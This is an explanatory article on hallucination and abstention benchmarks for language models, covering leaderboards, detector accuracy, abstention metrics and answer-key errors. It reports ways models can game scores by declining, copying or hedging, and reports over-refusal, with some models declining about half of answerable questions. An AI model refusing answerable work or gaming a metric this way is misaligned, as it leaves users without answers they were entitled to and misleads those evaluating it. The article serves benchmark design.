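A program that copied sentences from the article would never hallucinate. Vectara agrees with this objection in a response reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. It says that it measures factual consistency, not summary quality, that a model which only copied would do badly at everything else, and that nobody should use the leaderboard on its own.

The 20% limit now prevents a model from returning the whole article, but a model could still copy part of it, such as the first 100 words of a 500-word article. The result would be faithful but might omit everything important.

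Very short summaries have a similar advantage. Suppose that each statement in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that a summary of *n* statements contains at least one hallucination is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 3% for three statements and almost 10% for ten. Two models could be equally careful with each statement, yet the one that wrote fuller summaries would have three times the hallucination rate. Vectara sets a maximum length but no minimum. In the older test it did exclude one-word and two-word replies, and Tamber and colleagues report that it counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal.

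Some rows from the table of 12 August 2025, which used the older and easier documents, suggest how much these effects matter in practice.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B (Ant Group) | 0.6% | 99.8% | 87 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview | 1.3% | 91.2% | 71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.5% | 100% | 116 |
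| QwQ-32B, preview (Alibaba) | 16.1% | 100% | 202 |
| Flan-T5-large (Google) | 18.3% | 99.3% | 21 |

Flan-T5-large, an old and small model, wrote by far the shortest summaries of the six and had the highest hallucination rate, so short summaries don't guarantee a low rate. Finix ranked first even though it answered nearly everything and wrote summaries of ordinary length. But when two good models are a few points apart and one writes summaries about 50% longer, as Claude 4 Sonnet did compared with Kimi-K2, length may explain part of the gap. Measuring the hallucination rate per statement would remove that doubt.

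### How well detectors match human readers

Everything so far assumes that HHEM can recognise a hallucination. Vectara argues that detecting hallucinations is much easier than never producing any. It adds that the detector's scores must correlate highly with human judgements.

FaithBench tests that condition. Much of the evidence on this question comes from Vectara. Its staff co-wrote FaithBench, and nine of the later FaithJudge paper's ten authors worked at Vectara at the time or had done the research there. They had little reason to make HHEM look bad, so their unflattering results are more credible.

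Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten models from Vectara's older leaderboard and looked for articles on which five automatic detectors, including HHEM and two OpenAI models, disagreed most. Some source passages were designed to cause errors, such as one that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked the unsupported parts of each summary. At least two annotators read each summary separately, then had a chance to discuss their disagreements. The published set has 660 summaries of 66 passages.

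The annotators labeled anything suspicious "unwanted" if it was a clear hallucination that a reader would object to, "benign" if it was an addition that common knowledge supports, and "questionable" if the verdict depended on who was judging.

Even specialists found faithfulness difficult to judge. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion it reached 0.75 for the clear-cut labels, but only 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category. No detector can closely match human judgments on cases where the readers disagree.

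The treatment of borderline labels also affects the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 49% of its summaries affected. When questionable and benign ones counted too, the figure rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. About a fifth of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. A company that wants helpful background in its summaries might prefer such a model, but one that forbids outside information would not. Vectara's current instructions are strict and prohibit any inference or use of internal knowledge.

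The detectors did badly. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of faithful summaries it passes. A detector that flagged nothing would get 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 58%, the commercial HHEM-2.1 got 56%, and its free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, got 51%.

Those results exaggerate the problem for ordinary summaries, since Bao and colleagues chose passages on which the detectors disagreed. Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on FaithBench and three other collections of human-marked summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 53% on FaithBench, under slightly different counting rules, but between 64% and 77% on the others. GPT-4o, given the instructions from Google's FACTS test, had 66% on FaithBench and between 76% and 83% on the others. The detectors are useful but still make many mistakes.

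On the hard cases in FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open missed nearly all the clearly hallucinated summaries but rarely raised a false alarm. Tamber and colleagues report its balanced accuracy and F1 score. Because these measures weigh the two kinds of error differently, together they imply that it flagged about 8% of the clearly hallucinated summaries and passed about 97% of the faithful ones. Splitting each summary into separate claims before checking raised its balanced accuracy from 53% to 67%.

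A detector that misses so much could still put models in a sensible order. FaithBench ranks the ten models by unwanted hallucinations in close to the same order as Vectara's older leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). Presumably the models that most often make obvious errors, which HHEM can catch, also most often make subtle ones. This agreement supports using the leaderboard to separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives much less support to the published percentages or to small differences near the top.

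DEV.co says the detector now in use is HHEM-2.3, a commercial version newer than any Bao and colleagues tested. It may well be better, but the FaithBench results can't show by how much.

### Giving the judge worked examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve hallucination detection with FaithJudge. An ordinary model judge receives an article and a summary and checks whether they agree. FaithJudge also gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations people found in them, the relevant parts of the source, and the labels. Errors that recur in those summaries, such as confusing the same two people, indicate where a new summary is likely to go wrong.

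The method was tested on FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each article. The judge received nine of them with human annotations and marked the tenth, and its verdict was compared with the human label for that summary.

| Judge | Best balanced accuracy without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 61% |

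The examples helped the larger models a great deal but didn't help the smallest one. A majority vote of three judges scored 81%, lower than o3-mini-high alone.

The 84% comes from 599 summaries that people had labelled either clearly hallucinated or clearly faithful. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (87%). Tamber and colleagues left borderline cases out of this score. FaithJudge split on those much as people do, flagging 38 of 67 questionable summaries and 34 of 84 benign ones.

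Tamber and colleagues then built a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models. Most of them also appear in Vectara's August 2025 table, some as slightly different releases.

| Model | HHEM leaderboard | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
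| GPT-4.5, preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

Every rate is higher under FaithJudge, and for o3-mini-high it is about 15 times as high. Among the 12 models on the poster, o3-mini-high falls from first place to sixth, although it was the most accurate judge in the experiment. DeepSeek R1-0528 rises from last to third. The two leaderboards use different texts and tasks, so the detector isn't the only possible cause. But one would expect higher rates if HHEM had been missing many of the subtler errors.

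FaithJudge needs people to annotate summaries of every article it uses. Tamber and colleagues count 75 such articles in FaithBench, about a hundredth of the number in Vectara's current set. The choice is therefore between Vectara's large private set with a weaker detector and FaithBench's small public set with a better judge. For a buyer comparing two leading models, the better judge is probably more useful, because extra articles don't correct an error the detector makes consistently.

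### Counting an evasion as a failure

Google's FACTS suite penalizes evasive answers in the score itself, so readers don't have to check a second column. Cheng and colleagues describe its document part, FACTS Grounding, in which a model must answer a request using only a supplied document. Model judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and then whether the document supports it. A response that fails the first check counts as a failure even if the document supports every claim in it. The original version combined the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which reduced the influence of any one judge's preferences.

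In the earlier example of 1,000 articles, this rule removes the reward for declining. If the model attempts every article and its faithful summaries are all adequate, it succeeds on 922 and scores 92.2% under the FACTS rule. If it declines the 50 hard ones, it succeeds on 912 and its score falls to 91.2%, although its hallucination rate under Vectara's formula improves from 7.8% to 4.0%. Copying out an irrelevant paragraph or writing a single vague sentence wouldn't raise its score either, as long as the judges recognise that the response is inadequate.

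A drawback of this method is that an honest abstention scores no better than a hallucination. That is reasonable when the document contains what the user asked for, because the model could have answered from it, but it would be unfair if the document didn't contain the answer.

Gemini 3 Pro led at launch, in December 2025, with a score of 68.8%. That score averages all four parts of the suite, so a company that wants a model for RAG should look at the document score on its own.

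The closed-book part has the same weakness as other tests that score accuracy. It reports a hedging rate, the share of questions that a model doesn't attempt, but this rate doesn't affect the accuracy score. A model with 60% accuracy that hedges on 30% of the questions gives 10 wrong answers per hundred questions, while one with the same accuracy that never hedges gives 40. Both contribute the same amount to the FACTS average.

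### One hallucination in a piece of legal work

Summaries and document-based answers test only short writing based on a text the model has been given. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, argues that most legal benchmarks have the same limitation, because they ask a model to read a contract, answer a question or compare cases. Its Legal Agent Benchmark tests agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. Vals AI, which runs its own version, says the agent can search, read, write and edit files, run commands, and use aids for producing Word documents, slides and spreadsheets. Each task has its own list of criteria.

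Artificial Analysis runs a separate version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. A piece of work earns credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule that one material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. A panel of three models marks the work, which must also agree with the task's source documents. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a main factor in deciding which work lawyers preferred.

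Suppose an agent reviews a folder of leases and advises a client which ones the client can end early. Its memo might identify the right leases and meet every criterion, but cite a notice clause that none of the leases contains. The memo could pass under the criteria alone but fails under the new rule, which is closer to how a supervising lawyer would treat it.

This tests several things that summarising doesn't. The agent has to find the relevant documents and keep facts straight as it moves between files. A date it misreads early on may end up in the final advice. It also has to be both complete and faithful. An agent that declined the task, copied out a lease or wrote two cautious sentences would avoid hallucinating but fail the criteria.

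The word "material" also helps, because the legal test is meant to penalize only errors that would change a reader's decision, while Vectara's detector doesn't distinguish these from trivial ones. But the judges have to decide which errors are material, and the disagreements among FaithBench's annotators suggest that borderline cases will be hard to settle.

The test was hard to pass even without the new rule. When it launched the earlier version, Artificial Analysis reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks, or 17 out of 120. Requiring a model to meet every criterion can produce a gap this large. If a task had 30 criteria and a model met each one independently with a probability of 93.6%, it would meet all of them about 14% of the time. Scores from version 1.1 aren't comparable with these because the test changed.

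All-or-nothing scoring also makes the result less informative about hallucination. An agent could score zero because it invented a clause, missed a deadline in the documents or openly said that it couldn't finish. The hallucination rule changes the result only for work that would otherwise have passed. At launch, 13 of the 28 models didn't fully pass a single task, so even frequent hallucinations wouldn't have lowered their scores.

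## Telling good abstention from needless refusal

A model can lower its hallucination rate in either Artificial Analysis's or Vectara's ranking by declining more often. The scores don't show whether it declined the right things, because neither company separates the questions or articles a model should attempt from those it should decline.

### Four outcomes

A question may or may not be answerable, and the model may or may not answer it, which gives four possible outcomes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls them true commitment, false commitment, true abstention and false abstention. A false commitment is any answer to a question the model should have declined, and a false abstention is a failure to answer a question it should have answered.

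Suppose that two models each face 60 answerable questions and 40 unanswerable ones.

| | Selective model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered | 57 | 30 |
| Answerable, declined (false abstention) | 3 | 30 |
| Unanswerable, answered (false answer) | 4 | 4 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 36 | 36 |

Both models gave false answers to 10% of the unanswerable questions, so they would tie on a test made up only of those questions. But the timid model declined half of the questions it should have answered, while the selective model declined only 5%.

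Researchers often report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Both models here have a recall of 90%. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, is 92% for the selective model (36 out of 39) and 55% for the timid one (36 out of 66). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 91% for the selective model and 68% for the timid one. None of these figures measures whether the models answered the answerable questions correctly, so a reader also needs the accuracy.

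### Answerable by whom?

Nobody can answer a question about the symptoms of an invented disease. Other questions would be easy to answer if the user had supplied one more fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Sometimes the answer is in standard textbooks, but the model never learned it.

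Every question in AA-Omniscience has a documented answer. If a false abstention means declining a question that someone can answer, every abstention on the test is false, and it would be odd to invite models to abstain. Abstentions can be divided into right and false ones only by whether the model itself could have answered, which the results can't show. Each model gets each question once, so when it declines, there is no evidence of what it would have said. Its accuracy falls by the same amount whether it withheld a right answer or never had one.

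Whether a question is answerable also depends on the date and the format. Kirichenko and colleagues treat some questions about current events as unanswerable because the answer changed after the models' training data ended. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice question with "I don't know" among the options always has an answer to choose, and its evaluation removes that option from an older benchmark.

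### Questions that a model should decline

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues, most of them at Meta, sort the unanswerable ones into six kinds: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. They made some of the missing-context questions from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

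No model did best on every set of questions. Abstention recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on a medical set. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same on average. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts.

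These results cover models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because they found precision was generally high. *TIAR* (2026), a later paper on training models to abstain, uses F1 as its main score on the same benchmark, so a model can't score well just by declining more often.

Newer models still have trouble with missing information. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 744 questions, some from AbstentionBench. With no instruction about abstaining, the 4-billion-parameter model declined 47% of the unanswerable questions and the 8-billion-parameter model declined 48%. Neither declined any answerable questions, so on this test their only mistakes about when to answer were answering questions they should have declined.

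Asking about things that don't exist avoids most arguments over which questions are answerable. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on a subset still suggested that 4.6% of the names were real, but leaving those out didn't change the findings. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't abstain.

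The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest of the 23 models, went wrong on 6% of invented terms when asked whether the term existed, but on 42% when asked what it meant. A model that can identify an invented term may still treat it as real when the user's question assumes that it is, and users seldom begin by asking whether something exists.

Specialised training didn't reliably reduce hallucination. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its general counterpart. But SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model that Jung and Gonen used as its baseline.

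Of the six models tested on the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate (7%) and Gemma 3 12B had the highest (73%). Jung and Gonen then asked about common things that do exist. The models that were best at declining questions about made-up concepts, including Llama, also tended to decline more of these real questions, so part of their success came from a general tendency to abstain. Abstention rates on made-up concepts correlated more strongly with those on rare but real concepts (0.78) than with those on common ones (0.31). A model that is good at rejecting made-up concepts may therefore decline many obscure questions that do have answers. Those are false abstentions only if the model could have answered correctly.

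### Declining half of the questions

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked only about real things. The researchers picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. The wording didn't invite the model to abstain, so the results show how often each model declines by default. Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions.

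Three models declined about half of the questions: gpt-oss-20b (56%), GPT-5 mini (50%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). Robertson and colleagues consider this excessive. The table compares GPT-5 mini with an earlier small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B with a Gemma model of similar size. "Off target" means the overview didn't match a reference description of the subject. The figures for the two OpenAI models are calculated from the published rates.

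| Model | Declined | Off target | On target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 22% | 78% |

Llama and Gemma were on target equally often, but Llama declined many questions where Gemma made something up. If the two models know about equally much, Llama's caution cost almost nothing. (Robertson and colleagues also publish a rate that leaves abstentions out of the denominator. It is 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma, so the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear.)

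GPT-5 mini seems to have lost more by being cautious. Per hundred questions, it gave 18 fewer off-target overviews than GPT-4.1 mini but also 32 fewer on-target ones. Unless it can answer far fewer questions correctly than the older model, many of its abstentions were needless. Some may still have been justified, because an on-target overview can get the three facts wrong. Among the larger commercial models, about 40% of responses contained exactly one false fact.

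The benchmark's main score does not show the difference. Robertson and colleagues give an abstention one point out of a possible three, so GPT-5 mini earned about 17 points out of 100 by declining to answer, before an adjustment for difficulty. Its final score was 49.6, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 48.1. A buyer looking only at these scores would think the two models were much alike, though GPT-4.1 mini answers nearly every question and GPT-5 mini declines about half.

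### Measuring both errors

The comparison between GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini involves guesswork about what each model knows. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, avoids this by first finding out which questions a model can answer. The study covers three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, that answer questions from five retrieved passages. Each model sees the same questions with good passages, with a mix of good and irrelevant ones, with only irrelevant ones, and with a passage that Setiawan altered to support a wrong answer. In one altered passage, Anne Archer replaces Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You".

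One measure is the share of questions that a model answers when it should abstain because the passages are irrelevant or misleading. The other measures false abstention. Setiawan takes the questions that a model answered correctly from good passages, then counts how many of them it declines under another method or with poorer passages. A question therefore counts as "answerable" only if the same model has already answered it correctly.

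The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. The last column covers the mixed passages, which still contain the answer.

| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Declined a question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 2% |
| Told to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 42% | 9% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 38% | 12% |
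| Answer compared with the model's own memory | 13% | 56% |
| Passages compared with the model's own memory | 14% | 51% |

Checking against memory prevents most of the false answers, but the models then decline more than half of the questions that they could have answered. A ranking based on the middle column alone would put these two methods at the top. (With good passages only, the model in the second row has a false abstention rate of exactly zero, but only because its right answers there define the set of questions that it can answer.)

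The kind of unanswerable question matters as much as the method. Models instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the questions when all the passages were irrelevant, but 42% when one passage was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Someone who tested these models only with irrelevant passages would conclude that they hardly ever answer when they shouldn't. Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes a model check whether the passages contain an answer, and a misleading passage does. Larger models may do better, but the study didn't test any.

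### Replies that are hard to classify

A grader has to put every reply into one of a few categories, and some replies, especially hedged guesses, don't fit well into any of them. Under the 2025 grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, hedged guesses count as "not attempted", so a model that hedges gets no credit for a right guess and no penalty for a wrong one.

That second effect could be large. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 60% and its net score is 20. If it put "I don't know, but it could be" in front of 25 of its wrong answers, its hallucination rate would fall to 10% and its net score would rise to 45. The user would still read 25 false suggestions. The warning has some value because it gives the user a reason to check, but the model would still get only 50 questions right.

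Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, handle hedges by having the grader judge separately whether a reply expresses an inability to answer reliably and whether it attempts an answer. A hedged guess does both, so a ranker could report hedges in a separate column and let readers decide how to count them.

Even a plain abstention can come with false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their grader had counted as abstentions and found hallucinated information in 11. One model, asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, said it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision involving an airport shuttle train in Los Angeles.

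The AA-Omniscience grader gives safety refusals the same mark as admissions of ignorance, and Robertson and colleagues also count any refusal as an abstention. Rankers could fix this quite easily by recording the reason the model gives. Lim and colleagues do so with simple rules that look for safety-related wording, although a stated reason isn't always the real one.

An empty reply gives no reason for the missing answer. The model may have reached its text limit while still reasoning, which is a technical failure and not evidence about its judgment. Jackson and colleagues tell the grader to count an empty reply as "not attempted". Jung and Gonen leave unfinished replies from reasoning models out of their rates, while Li and Gu count a reply as a failure if the model never finishes reasoning. Depending on the test, the same unfinished reply can improve a model's hallucination rate, have no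 effect, or count against the model.

AA-Omniscience also counts a request for more context as "not attempted", which is reasonable when the question is complete. But asking the dog's owner for its weight is the best reply, and AbstentionBench rightly counts it as a success. In an office, asking for a document or a search tool may be more useful than answering or just saying "I don't know".

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. AA-Omniscience gives it full credit, since a single reply can't show whether it was a guess. When the passage is misleading, Setiawan counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one. Only 4% of the answers in that condition were correct. Some of those probably came from real knowledge, because a model that learned Tami Lynn's name in training can still give it despite the altered passage. Setiawan's rule makes sense for a company that needs answers to follow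 from its documents, but a user who only wanted the singer's name would be happy with the reply.

### What the instruction changes

Li and Gu also tried the same questions with a short instruction telling the model to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise abstain. The 4-billion-parameter model then correctly abstained on 75% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47%, while false abstentions rose only from 0% to 0.6%. The instruction contained no facts or hints about any particular question, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of the cases where information was missing.

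Its written reasoning supports this. One problem is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing. Models often note the gap, then make up a rate and give an exact price. The 4-billion-parameter model still answered more than 40% of the time when it had explicitly noted that something was missing. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern inside ten other models. The models' internal states carried information about whether a question was answerable before they had written a word, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

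A model's score on an abstention test therefore depends on at least how well it recognises questions it can't answer and how readily it then abstains. An instruction that invites "I don't know" mostly affects how readily it abstains, so the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Training can have the same effect. When Li and Gu gave the 4-billion-parameter model ten rounds of training on the payphone problem alone, it correctly abstained on 86% of the unanswerable questions without any instruction. The training taught it nothing about history or science, but it abstained more often in those subjects too. It also became slightly too cautious, with false abstentions rising to 3%.

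Inviting models to abstain can make them withhold right answers even when the evidence is good. In Setiawan's study, all five passages were good, but telling the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient reduced the share of questions they answered from 92% to 79%. Of the 378 answers that turned into abstentions, 54% had been wrong and 46% right. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an abstention scores zero, those abstentions raised the total score only slightly.

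AA-Omniscience includes an invitation to abstain and KGHaluBench doesn't, so a model that follows instructions closely but rarely abstains unprompted could do well on the first and badly on the second. Testing each model with and without the invitation would show how much its abstention depends on it.

### Asking for a confidence level

A tester can ask the model how sure it is instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Each buyer could then set a confidence cut-off based on how serious an error would be, rather than accepting the one implied by a ranker's penalty.

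Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a version of this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. Each model listed the information it would need to answer a question, rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 8.9% with this method, and every model improved.

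The models also withheld many right answers. On average, they got 69% of the questions they declined right when they had to answer. This can happen even when a model is well calibrated, because a model that is 70% sure should decline under a 90% confidence cut-off, though its answer would usually have been right. Still, right answers fell from 86.9% of all questions to 78.7%, so the models gave up about two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. If each wrong answer lost a point, as in AA-Omniscience, the average score would have fallen from about 74 to 70.

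The same cut-off worked much better on 300 open questions, for which five of the models had to write short answers. Wrong answers fell from 41% of the questions to 27%, while right answers fell only from 59% to 56%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the score would have risen from about 18 to 28. A cut-off that suits one kind of question can evidently be a poor choice for another.

The confidence ratings were also unreliable on the open questions. Even when a model rated its information at 0.9 or more on average, only 67% of its answers were right. Models rated separate pieces of information, so the ratings needn't equal the chance that the final answer is correct, but a user who read 0.9 as a 90% chance would be badly misled. Şenol therefore treats the cut-off as a setting to adjust by trial. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 on the multiple-choice questions changed the share answered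 by less than one percentage point, because the models seldom gave ratings in between.

Confidence ratings have done no better on questions about images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated their confidence, and a low figure counted as an abstention. The paper scores decisions about when to answer on a correlation scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Answering on their own, the two models reached at most 0.33 and 0.43 under any of the methods tested, compared with an estimated 0.83 for human experts. The human figure was extrapolated from other tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

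A ranking based on confidence would have to measure both calibration and how well a model's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets half of its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which answers to trust.

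## Errors in answer keys and in the models that grade

The formulas in the earlier sections assume that every answer is graded correctly. A model can lose a mark for a true answer if the answer key is wrong or the grader misjudges the reply, and that answer can then be counted as a hallucination.

### Wrong answers in the key

In version 1.1 of its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis updated questions that "were ambiguous or had errors", but its notes don't give the number. The company also dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published and added new ones, so the change in scores can't show how much the errors had affected them.

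*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) estimates that about 3% of the questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test are faulty or have a faulty answer key. One person wrote each question and answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if a second person independently gave the same answer. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions. A ChatGPT model graded those answers and marked 56 wrong, and the team read all 56. In 15 cases the answer was right and the model had graded it incorrectly. In another 13 the third person had misread a source or left out part of the answer. The remaining 28 had faults in the question or the key, which gives the estimate of about 3%.

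Many of the faults were questions with more than one defensible answer rather than simple mistakes. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Reputable sources disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so the question about it had two right answers. The 3% error estimate could also be too low, because three people who relied on the same mistaken web page would agree with one another.

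### How Google cleaned SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in steps to the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified, and tracked how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove near-duplicates and questions that share a source | 2,664 | 54.4 |
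| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the questions that Haas and colleagues removed from SimpleQA had nothing wrong with their answers. The benchmark was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed only 145 questions because of ambiguity or conflicting sources, though they also corrected some answers without removing the question.

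Those 145 questions were still 12% of the 1,218 that had reached that step, four times OpenAI's estimate for the whole set. How Haas and colleagues chose questions probably explains much of the difference. When they had to pick between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. A question with an incorrect answer key looks hard because any model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. Selecting for difficulty therefore tends to favour faulty questions over sound ones.

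The same thing can happen in AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis also selects for difficulty. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions has 20 false keys, and a ranker removes the 500 questions that are easiest for models. If all 20 false keys remain, the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The corrections in version 1.1 worked against this effect, but without a count, nobody outside the company can tell whether they outweighed it.

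Cleaning SimpleQA hardly changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 took the first three places on both versions. Subtracting the published changes from all 13 models' new scores shows that only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4.

Even those swaps may have had little to do with correcting errors. Four models' scores changed by statistically significant amounts, with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 losing between 3.5 and 4.4 points and o4-mini gaining 2.9. A filter that favoured questions GPT-4o had got wrong was likely to lower its score, and the two Claude models may have had the same knowledge gaps as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a few per cent of faulty questions can leave the ranking almost unchanged, at least when the gaps between models are as wide as they were in 2025.

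### What a false key costs a good model

The scores themselves are more sensitive, especially for the best models. According to figures from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 of every hundred questions right and about 12 wrong. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, and Fable 5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, then two of its 12 wrong marks are errors in the key. Correcting the key would give it 81 right answers and 10 wrong ones, lower its hallucination rate from 57% (12/21) to 53% (10/19), and raise its net score from 67 to 71.

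The table makes the same assumption for a weaker model and for an imaginary model that knows every answer.

| Model | Marked right | Marked wrong | Wrong marks due to the key | Hallucination rate as marked | Hallucination rate with a corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 4% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 17% | 57% | 53% |
| Knows every answer | 98% | 2% | 100% | 100% | Nothing to count |

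False keys therefore matter more as models improve. A model that knew every answer would have the worst possible hallucination rate, because it would be marked wrong only on questions with false keys, and it would have answered all of them. No current model is close to that point, but false keys already account for a sixth of Fable 5.2's apparent errors, which is a large share.

The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation shows the largest effect it could have on a model's wrong marks. The actual effect would be smaller because Fable 5.2 wouldn't know the true answer to every faulty question and would sometimes abstain. A false key can also help a model that learned the same mistake from the same source, because the model gets a point for a hallucination.

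Gemini 4 Carbon was marked wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, so it can't have contradicted a false answer key more often than that. This puts a rough limit on the problem, though the model may have abstained on other faulty questions.

Outsiders could measure the error rate more directly, because Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its questions. Jackson and colleagues released 600 from the original set. If experts checked 600 randomly chosen questions and found 12 wrong answer keys, they could estimate the true error rate at about 1% to 3%.

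### When the grader rejects a right answer

OpenAI's check of SimpleQA also measured how often the grader made mistakes. The third person gave about 959 answers that matched the key, and the grader rejected 15 of them, or 1.6%. In a separate check, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded model responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

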